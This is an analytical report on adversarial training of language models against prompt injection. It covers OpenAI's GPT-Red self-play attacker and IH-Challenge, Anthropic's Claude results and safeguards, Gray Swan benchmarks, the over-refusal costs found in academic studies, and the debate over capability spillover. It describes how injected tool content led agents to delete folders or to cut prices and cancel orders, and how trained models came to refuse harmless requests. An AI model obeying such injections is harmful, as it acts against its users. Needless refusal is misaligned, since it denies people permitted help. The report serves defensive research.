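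The attacker is a language model with fixed weights and no safety guardrails. For each task, it writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on whether the answer passed the check, up to a set number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then trains on the final message. The attacks get harder over time because GPT-5-Mini keeps improving. Some tasks instead contain a harmless request reworded to look forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. When these tasks were left out, the finished model refused far more often.

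The model's average robustness, meaning the share of conflicts in which it followed the higher-priority instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Its scores on general benchmarks changed little, and user preference fell slightly. The model also became better at resisting prompt injections against agents. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100%, although that test was fixed and so has the same weakness as Google's. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the share rose only from 88% to 91%.

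In a more demanding test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the models. The attackers could refine their attacks as often as they liked and shared a bounty, usually of $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the adversarially trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (52 on average, compared with 33). Having the model check its own answers for violations reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

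These results compare one model before and after a known round of training, so they are better evidence that adversarial training works than Google's comparison of two generations of Gemini. But the trained GPT-5-Mini was an experimental version, so this test on its own places IH-Challenge only at the second degree of adoption, where a leading laboratory has tested the technique. OpenAI then expanded the IH-Challenge tasks for a much larger project that contributed to released models.

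### GPT-Red and self-play

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe that project. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it improve by competing. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender delete a folder.
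2. Let GPT-Red draft an attack, test it on the defender and revise it as often as the budget allows.
3. Check that the final attack follows the rules, for example by changing only material that a real outsider could control. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the task.
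6. Update both models and start again.

GPT-Red does better when it tests and revises an attack than when it makes the same number of separate attempts, because it can use each failure to improve the next attempt. It can also write small programs to vary its attacks systematically.

GPT-Red trained against many defenders because, in early runs with only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks and kept repeating them. Training against a varied group, each resistant to different attacks, pushed it to look for each defender's weaknesses. In a trial with nine fixed defenders, an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others.

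In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker was worth the effort. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker became the most robust and improved fastest. Training only the attacker was less useful, because the attacker got better at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating others.

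Most of the tasks, which included web browsing, email, calendars and coding, came from OpenAI's ordinary post-training data. The team turned them into security tests by letting the attacker edit one tool response or a few unimportant files. This makes it fairly easy to extend the training whenever the models gain new abilities.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run, though OpenAI gives no absolute figure for the computation. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because releasing it would give attackers a powerful tool.

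After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and mixed them with ordinary tasks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, the production model. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. OpenAI had trained earlier models the same way with weaker versions of the attacker, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). On either account, GPT-5.5 had already gone through some of this training.

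### How well the training worked in OpenAI's tests

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, rebuilt from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human contestants had found one in 13%. It also practised on a simulation of an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real system to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

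OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case. These results are encouraging because the attacks were some of the hardest OpenAI had, but they also show that the model could still fail often against strong attacks absent from its training.

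Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in the contest scenarios, and none of the original human attacks from the contest did. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version. The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Much else changed between those two models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to GPT-Red, but OpenAI trained specifically against this kind of attack, and it is hard to think of another change that would have had such a large effect.

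OpenAI continued the approach in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. These tests again used attacks from GPT-Red, the family of attackers OpenAI used in training, so they can't rule out weaknesses that GPT-Red has never found.

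### The Gray Swan test

The best check on this comes from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. People competed to find indirect prompt injections in 28 realistic scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across different models.

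An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5, so the full version of GPT-Red brought almost no improvement on these attacks. This suggests that the latest round of adversarial training mostly taught GPT-5.6 to resist attacks like GPT-Red's. Adversarial training may still have helped both models, since GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

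Results for the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Terra as a cheaper alternative to Sol, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest of the three. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the indirect-attack success rates that OpenAI published in its August update to the card.

| Model | OpenAI's tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
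|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most robust of the three models in OpenAI's tests and by far the least robust in Gray Swan's. The number of attempts explains why the percentages in the last column are higher, but the order is more likely reversed because the two tests contain different attacks. A company choosing a model for an agent could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it read.

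For Sol, the two tests agree fairly well about a single attempt, which succeeded 3.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 0.38$$

The measured figure was 20.0%. Sol's failures must therefore cluster in certain scenarios, where repeated attempts often work, while it resists consistently in others.

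Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, scored 16.5% for 15 attempts. Anthropic had an interest in publishing a test on which its model came first, but the test conditions didn't obviously favour Claude. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, while the publicly available versions of its competitors' models may have had some. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, took the results as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, though he thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible.

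### Claude and its external safeguards

Anthropic has published much less about its training than Google or OpenAI. In a post about browser use with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning on simulated web content containing prompt injections, rewarding Claude for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic generates the attacks, how many it uses or how much computation the training takes. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, which supports counting it as the same general method.

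Anthropic also runs classifiers that scan incoming material for attacks. These are separate from the model, so results that include them can't show what training alone achieved. The post reports results for the Chrome extension with and without such safeguards, using an attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 13.8% against the older Sonnet 4.5. With the latest safeguards, the rates fell to 1.4% for Opus and 1.9% for Sonnet. Adding the safeguards to either model therefore reduced successful attacks more than switching from Sonnet to Opus did.

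Repeated attempts could still overcome Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Success rates also depend on the setting. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from its system card. When it used a computer's graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt, and within 200 attempts they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

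By July 2026, the models alone had improved a great deal. The Opus 5 card gives these success rates per attempt, for models that reasoned before acting:

| Setting | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% |
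| Web browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Web browsing | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

The browsing results show why a model should be assessed separately from its safeguards. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5, but with them no attack succeeded against either model. In coding and computer use, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, so attacks succeeded in some scenarios even when the success rate per attempt was low. At least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios without safeguards, and in 4 with them.

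Anthropic doesn't say which changes to training made Opus 5 more robust. Its browsing test used environments that were not part of the model's training, so memorised examples can't explain the improvement there. But adversarial training, better reasoning and other changes could all have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did. There is good evidence that Anthropic uses adversarial training, but the evidence of how much it helps is weaker than OpenAI's from IH-Challenge.

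### What carried over from adversarial training on images

Researchers at Google and OpenAI connect this work to the earlier research on images. Shi and colleagues trace Gemini's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and Guo and colleagues compare joint training of an attacker and defender to the method of Mądry and colleagues. As in the image research, the basic loop is to attack the current model and train on the result.

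Language models also need to be tested against strong attacks, as image classifiers do. Google's fixed test used a weaker attacker than Gemini 2.5 would face, so it overstated robustness, much as single-step attacks did for image classifiers.

GPT-Red searches for attacks by writing text, observing the result and trying again, much as a human attacker would, whereas earlier methods followed a gradient. It can write almost anything, rather than only making tiny changes, but only in a place that an outsider could control. OpenAI also checks that the attack is valid and that the original task is still possible.

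The extra computation is also easier to spread across models. OpenAI could use one compute-intensive attacker to generate training data for a family of models, instead of running a new attack on every training batch.

In some tasks, GPT-Red uses an image generator to put instructions into a picture, such as an advertisement in a screenshot or a note on a scanned document. OpenAI drew GPT-5.6's training attacks from a set of environments that includes these tasks, so GPT-5.6 was probably trained on some adversarial images. If so, it would be a second case, after AdvProp, of a leading model trained on adversarial images. However, these pictures contain visible instructions rather than tiny changes to pixels, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on images than on text. This training therefore gives little reason to expect GPT-5.6 to resist the pixel attacks that defeated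 earlier multimodal models.

Developers also know less about how close an attack comes to the worst case for text than for images. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search for image attacks repeatedly, and the results suggested that it came near the worst case. Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against their finished, more robust version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually during training, so an attacker with less training would have missed some of the model's weaknesses.

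## What does adversarial post-training do to general capability?

OpenAI published the fullest comparison, which tested GPT-5-Mini before and after adversarial training. The model's science and mathematics scores barely changed, and its ordinary conversation became slightly worse. Google and OpenAI both say that adversarial training did not noticeably harm the models they released, but they have published too little for outsiders to check this. Academic studies of smaller models usually find losses, especially in conversation and in how readily a model answers harmless requests.

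### GPT-5-Mini before and after IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues measured general capability and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate | Comparisons won against OpenAI's o1 on questions typical of valuable ChatGPT use | 0.71 | 0.66 |
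| Preference score | Response style, by a measure meant to reflect what users like | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Over-refusal, IH-Challenge | Harmless tasks similar to some in the training data | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Over-refusal, TensorTrust | Harmless tasks adapted from an outside dataset | 0.91 | 0.90 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 0.01 is about a third of one problem and not evidence of improvement. The two falls in conversation quality are larger. Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions, while OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the same six rows under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading fits the first two rows but not the next two, although chance could explain some of the decline, since neither document gives error ranges for these scores. The perfect over-refusal score should be discounted somewhat because the model was trained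 on similar tasks. TensorTrust is the better test, and it shows almost no change.

As one of two precautions against damage, the team mixed a small set of ordinary tasks, such as tool use and writing, into the reinforcement learning to avoid a general decline. The model was still rewarded for ordinary work while it learned to resist attacks. The team doesn't report a run without these tasks, so it's unclear how much they helped.

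The second precaution was to include harmless tasks in which refusing counts as a failure. In one, the higher-priority message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, so the model should reveal it when asked. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the average over-refusal score, where higher is better, fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. For almost any product, that loss of helpfulness outweighs the gain in robustness. The model had apparently learned a shortcut such as "if you see a password, refuse".

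Adversarial training also compared well with some other defences. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-priority instruction after the attack, and having a second copy of the model rewrite each answer. Both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After adversarial training, adding such defences improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made both worse.

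### What Google and OpenAI say about their released models

Shi and colleagues dispute the idea that adversarial training always makes a model worse. They accept that academic studies have often found a small but noticeable loss, and that earlier work found an inherent trade-off in some settings. But they claim that a developer who makes "a concerted effort" can avoid the loss in practice. Google's effort included training Gemini on its own safe answers. Shi and colleagues say Google added the data to Gemini's training mixture because performance did not drop.

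Their published evidence is one number. An adversarially trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 at launch on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, which put it level with other top models. Scores on this kind of scale translate into win rates. If a model wins a share *p* of its comparisons against an opponent, its lead is about

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. By this formula, GPT-5-Mini's lead over o1 was worth about 156 points before adversarial training and 115 afterwards, a loss of about 40. The same loss could be hidden in Gemini's result. Without a matched model trained on everything except the attacks, an outsider can't tell whether Gemini would otherwise have scored 1392 or 1432. The score does rule out severe damage to conversation. It is less informative about agents, because people on LMArena mostly judge chat answers, while Google's training data concerned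 tools such as email. Google's decision to keep the data is better evidence that its internal tests went well, though it didn't publish them in a form that isolates the attacks.

OpenAI has published even less evidence for its statement about GPT-5.6. In the announcement of the GPT-Red project, Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI tested general capabilities, designed tests for over-refusal, and found that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected", but they give no scores. Their full paper also describes building over-refusal tests, but reports results only for robustness.

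OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes capability scores, but they compare different generations of model. On HealthBench Professional, a test of usefulness to clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. So many things changed between the two models that the gain could easily hide a loss from adversarial training, and GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks. OpenAI placed the attacks inside ordinary tasks that the model still had to finish, which gives some reason to believe its claim that no capability was lost, but the claim remains an assurance from the developer.

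### The losses in academic studies

Most academic work concerns jailbreaks, where the model should refuse. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding-space adversarial training for this purpose. Their main method, CAT, minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big]$$

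where *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to an answer. In the first part, *x* is a harmful request, δ the attack on its embeddings, *y* a safe answer and *ŷ* a harmful one. Training makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. The second part, the utility loss, rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Earlier researchers had found that without it a model might refuse everything.

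In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues also perturbed the values computed in the network's inner layers. The table compares models before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores written answers out of 10.

| Model and study | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
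|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues | 63.8% → 61.3% | 8.39 → 8.29 | 100% → 99.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Xhonneux and colleagues | 43.2% → 43.0% | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, Xhonneux and colleagues | 54.3% → 50.7% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, Xhonneux and colleagues | 69.4% → 67.3% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Gemma 2B, Xhonneux and colleagues | 38.9% → 38.3% | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |

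These models became much harder to attack in return. One standard attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, succeeded 87.5% of the time against the original Mistral and 17.5% of the time after adversarial post-training. The over-refusal test in the work of Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmless requests. It was deliberately hard, because all 40 were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in training.

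The same study shows that MMLU scores can miss a model's refusals of harmless requests. R2D2, an earlier method, uses input-space adversarial training on text. A model trained with it scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr, a comparable model without it, but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It had linked blunt phrasing with danger, so it refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that show a model where a user's message begins and ends, so the score didn't reflect this problem. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none.

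More recent methods have smaller side effects, but some remain. *AdvChain* (2025) trained two small reasoning models on examples of correcting their own unsafe reasoning. Their AIME 2024 scores fell from 51.3% to 49.3% and from 71.4% to 69.5%, a drop of roughly half a problem each, and they refused fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) reported little loss in multiple-choice accuracy but still some increase in over-refusal.

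### Why the results might differ

The simplest explanation is that the models were trained to do different things. In Xhonneux and colleagues' work, the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that", so a model could do better in training by refusing more. Blanket refusal would fail in prompt-injection training, where the model should usually ignore the injection and finish the user's task. The capability losses in the academic studies are therefore weak evidence about prompt-injection training, and the good results at Google and OpenAI are weak evidence that jailbreak training does no harm.

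Some of the academic losses may come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from the attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a second method, CAPO, and repeated the training without attacks. Phi-3-Mini lost 4.1 points on MMLU without attacks and only 2.2 with them, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have caused its loss. Gemma lost 0.1 points without attacks and 1.4 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar control for Llama 3, and there the attacks seem to have caused the loss, because refusal training alone left MMLU at 63.9%.

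Mixing in ordinary data can't explain the whole difference, since academic researchers do it too. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) includes a utility loss in the basic objective. CAT and R2D2 both used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one and still produced models that refused too much. How the ordinary data is used may matter more than the amount. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results by penalising changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations than by fine-tuning it on those conversations. Akhondzadeh and colleagues apply a similar penalty to answers the model writes itself. Google's use of Gemini's own answers follows the same principle of staying close to what the model already does.

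Adversarial training with reinforcement learning can also reduce helpfulness. In OpenAI's IH-Challenge, helpfulness collapsed in the reinforcement learning run that left out the tasks against over-refusal. A reward that made needless refusals score poorly helped. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that models must learn to reason about unsafe readings of a request without letting those readings determine the answer.

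Model size is the hardest explanation to test. Most of the academic models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try a model with 70 billion. Larger models may have more capacity to learn a defence without losing other abilities, but none of these studies applied one method across a wide range of sizes within a single model family. The starting model matters, since at 7 billion parameters Mistral lost 3.6 points on MMLU and Llama 2 lost 0.2.

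The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the apparent gap between OpenAI's results and the academic ones. GPT-5-Mini's exam scores held steady while its conversation scores fell, and most of the models in Xhonneux and colleagues' study show a milder version of this pattern. After adversarial training, Zephyr's MMLU score fell by 6% and its MT-Bench score by 24%. Llama 3 is an exception, since its MMLU score fell proportionally more. Still, a laboratory that tested only science and mathematics would often miss a loss that conversation tests would detect.

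### Capability and usefulness in deployment

General capability is how well a model performs tasks, but a model's usefulness also depends on whether its developer is willing to release it, and for which tasks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails a week, ten of which contain an attack. If 10.8% of attacks succeed, about one gets through each week, compared with about one every seven weeks if 1.4% succeed. At the lower rate, the agent may be no better at writing replies, but far more people could reasonably let it read their email.

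In its post on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that improvements in resisting prompt injection had "informed our decision" to move the Claude for Chrome extension from a research preview to a beta open to all Max subscribers. It didn't say that the improvements made Claude better at browsing. Anthropic's statement is fairly direct evidence that robustness affects what a company is willing to offer, though the company didn't say whether it would have expanded access without the improvements.

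Adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement in the email example. The two rates come from Anthropic's tests of the extension, one for Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards and the other for Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards outside the model, and Opus differs from Sonnet in more than its training against attacks.

Shi and colleagues expect the same constraint across the industry, and warn that without robust defences, developers won't be able to deploy agents in some settings. Defences can also make a capable model less useful. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which include classifiers outside the model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but can also interfere with harmless work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, in which case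 Sol's higher benchmark scores don't reflect the help they get.

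## How large has the capability spillover been?

Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether robustness research makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who helped invent AugMix, thinks most adversarial robustness research doesn't make them more capable. In a 2022 post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, he and a co-author wrote that nearly all methods for defending vision models against attack don't improve clean accuracy, and that adversarial training lowers it dramatically. For text, they thought automated attacks did little for general capability, though examples people wrote to fool a model did seem to help.

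Hendrycks also said that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would move into the field, and safety researchers should leave it to them. Hendrycks treats ImageNet accuracy as the main measure of general capability in vision, because models that do well on it tend to do well on many other tasks. Critics replied that unreliability keeps customers from using AI in many jobs, so any robustness method that works in practice makes AI products more valuable.

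### What the two sides mean by capability

Hendrycks's position rests on the idea that intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) conclude that a method that raises both a safety score and general ability may not have reduced total risk. They call the rise in general ability a capabilities externality and advise researchers to measure it directly, for example by checking how a new defence affects ImageNet accuracy. They add that many other people already work on capabilities.

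Hendrycks defended this as a practical rule for a field full of competition and motivated reasoning. Researchers can easily persuade themselves that building stronger models will help safety later, and a rule against measurable capability gains leaves less room for this than case-by-case judgement. Hendrycks's example, from outside robustness, was InstructGPT, a language model that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Hendrycks believed that this work made ChatGPT arrive sooner and drew billions of dollars into AI.

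The critics' best argument is that some capability spillover is acceptable if the safety gains are much larger. One critic preferred ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress to one unit of safety progress alone, and thought that avoiding all spillover would mean giving up realistic safety methods for small delays. The same critic made a rough guess, with no data behind it, that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

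Hendrycks answered that value and capability are different. A safer product may reach the market sooner, but Hendrycks expected this to matter much less than direct work on capabilities. The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, since adversarial post-training can make a developer more willing to release an agent without making the agent better at science or mathematics. The estimate below is of general capability, which Hendrycks's claim concerns and a before-and-after test can measure.

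### The techniques compared

The table shows where each of the main techniques came from, how far it spread and what it added to ordinary performance. It leaves out sharpness-aware minimisation and checkpoint averaging within a single run because both come mainly from research on optimisation and ordinary generalisation.

| Technique | Robustness origin | Highest adoption | Reason for use | Best measured gain on ordinary tasks | Still in use? |
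|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | Clear | Released leading classifier, 2019 | Capability | 0.7 points on ImageNet with the largest networks | No later flagship announced |
| Pyramid Adversarial Training | Clear | Tested by Google | Capability and distribution shift | 1.8 points on ImageNet, or 0.9 with more pretraining | No flagship announced |
| DeepMind's two-token training | Clear | Tested by DeepMind | Capability and robustness | 1.1 points on ImageNet | No flagship announced |
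| AdvXL and Double Visual Defense | Clear | Academic papers only | Robustness | None established | No flagship announced |
| VILLA | Clear | Record-setting model with a planned release, 2020 | Capability | 1.15 points averaged over six image-and-text tasks | No later flagship announced |
| FreeLB, SMART and ALUM | Clear | Tested by Microsoft | Capability | About 1 point on the larger language tests | No flagship announced |
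| SiFT | Clear | DeBERTa's record scores, but not its released weights | Capability | 0.8 points on GLUE | No later flagship announced |
| NEFTune | Clear, though it drops the adversarial search | Academic papers only | Capability | Higher win rates, partly from longer answers | Unknown |
| AugMix | Clear | Tested by Google and DeepMind | Robustness | Mainly a gain on damaged images | Absent from the leading recipes examined |
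| Mixup and random erasing | Mixed | Leading classifiers of the early 2020s | Mostly capability | 1.5 points on ImageNet from mixup | Absent from four leading encoders of 2025 |
| RoPE-box jittering | Clear but narrow | DINOv3, 2025 | Robustness | Not measured separately | Yes, as of 2025 |
| WiSE-FT | Clear | Tested by several laboratories | Robustness | 1.6 points on ImageNet | As one step of WARP |
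| Model soups | Mixed | Llama 3, 2024 | Probably capability | 0.7 points on ImageNet, with no figure for Llama 3 | Related merging in K2-Horizon, 2026 |
| WARM | Clear | Gemma 3, 2025 | More reliable reward models | 79.4% win rate on summaries | Yes, as of 2025 |
| WARP | Partial | Gemma 3, 2025 | Capability with less forgetting | Higher reward at the same distance from the starting model | Yes, as of 2025 |
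| DoReMi | Clear | Tested by Google DeepMind | Capability | 6.5 points over a default data mixture, none over a tuned one | No flagship announced |
| Adversarial post-training on text | Clear | Common across laboratories | Robustness | None clear, with a slight loss in conversation | Yes |

A strict count requires that a technique clearly came from robustness research and that a developer used it to make a leading model more capable and released that model. Only AdvProp qualifies. DeBERTa's adversarial training does not, because Microsoft released pretrained weights that were made without it. VILLA is borderline because its inventors said only that they planned to release the models. Counting both would bring the total to three techniques, all from 2019 to 2021, each of which raised scores by about one point on the tests of its day.

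Even AdvProp's 0.7-point gain probably overstates how much the model's users benefited from robustness research. On EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp scored only 0.2 points higher than RandAugment, which did not come from robustness research. Google published both methods in the autumn of 2019, so a developer could have gotten most of the improvement from RandAugment instead, without computing adversarial attacks.

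By Hendrycks's test, this history mostly supports him on images. For a few months, a network trained on adversarial images held the ImageNet record among models with no extra training data. A few teams at large laboratories followed it up, but capabilities researchers did not take up the method in large numbers, and no one has announced using it in a later flagship model.

A broad count also includes mixup, random erasing, model soups and WARP, which came only partly from robustness research. Model soups affect this count most because they were used in Llama 3. Without them, the broad list for generative language models would include only WARP, plus WARM if better reward models also made Gemma 3 better at ordinary tasks.

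Two other entries could change the total greatly. DoReMi has the largest gain in the table, so the estimate would rise if a closed laboratory turned out to use it to choose pretraining data. Adversarial post-training is by far the most widespread technique, but it counts only if capability is defined to include a developer's willingness to deploy a model.

### Converting a gain into compute

Points on ImageNet, points on GLUE and win rates can't be added together. Researchers who study algorithmic progress use compute as a common unit. They count a method as a twofold improvement if it reaches the same result as the old method with half the compute.

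For language models, the calculation starts from the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss that a larger training run could remove. It falls roughly as a power of the compute *C*:

$$L-E=k\,C^{-a}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the part that no amount of training removes, and *k* and *a* are constants fitted to real training runs. Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by a fraction *d*. To match it with the old method, a developer would have to multiply the compute by some factor *m*, where *m*<sup>−*a*</sup> = 1 − *d*. Solving for *m* gives

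$$m=(1-d)^{-1/a}$$

In a hypothetical example, a robustness-derived method lowers a language model's loss from 2.40 to 2.39. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used an irreducible loss of 1.9 and found *a* = 0.093 for small transformers. With those values, the reduction is 0.4% of the total loss but 2% of the 0.50 above the irreducible loss. The formula gives 0.98<sup>−1/0.093</sup>, or about 1.24, so the improvement is equivalent to using about 24% more compute.

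The answer depends heavily on *a*. Gundlach and colleagues cite one earlier study with values between 0.092 and 0.106 and another, which used a different tokenizer and data, with a value of 0.154.

| Cut in reducible loss | Equivalent compute if *a* = 0.093 | Equivalent compute if *a* = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.24 times | 1.14 times |
| 5% | 1.74 times | 1.40 times |
| 10% | 3.10 times | 1.98 times |

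The factor also depends on the irreducible loss, *E*, which nobody can observe directly. If *E* were 1.7 instead of 1.9, the same improvement in loss from 2.40 to 2.39 would correspond to a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.24.

A developer then has to divide the gain, expressed as a multiple of ordinary training compute, by the multiple the method uses. Averaging existing models adds almost no compute. AdvProp with five attack steps takes seven times the usual training compute, counting each attack step and each of the two training passes per batch as one unit. It would therefore save training compute only if it matched the gain from increasing ordinary training compute more than sevenfold. The finished model still runs at the usual speed.

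The formula can't be applied to AdvProp's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet, because that gain is in accuracy rather than loss. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while loss also depends on how much probability the model gave them, so the same gain in accuracy can go with very different changes in loss. A gain of 0.7 points also means something different at 85% than at 60%. To get a compute figure, Google would have had to train ordinary EfficientNets with increasing amounts of compute until one matched the AdvProp version.

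Attack success rates are even less suitable, because they depend on the attacker and the number of attempts, and more ordinary training may not lower them at all. Adversarial training made GPT-5-Mini much harder for people to attack, but no amount of ordinary pretraining is known to have the same effect.

DoReMi is the only entry with a compute figure, because its inventors measured how soon the large model caught up with the baseline. The compute gain over the default data mixture was a factor of about 2.2, including the compute used to train the two small models. Over the tuned mixture, which DoReMi only matched, the factor was about one.

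### What drove algorithmic progress

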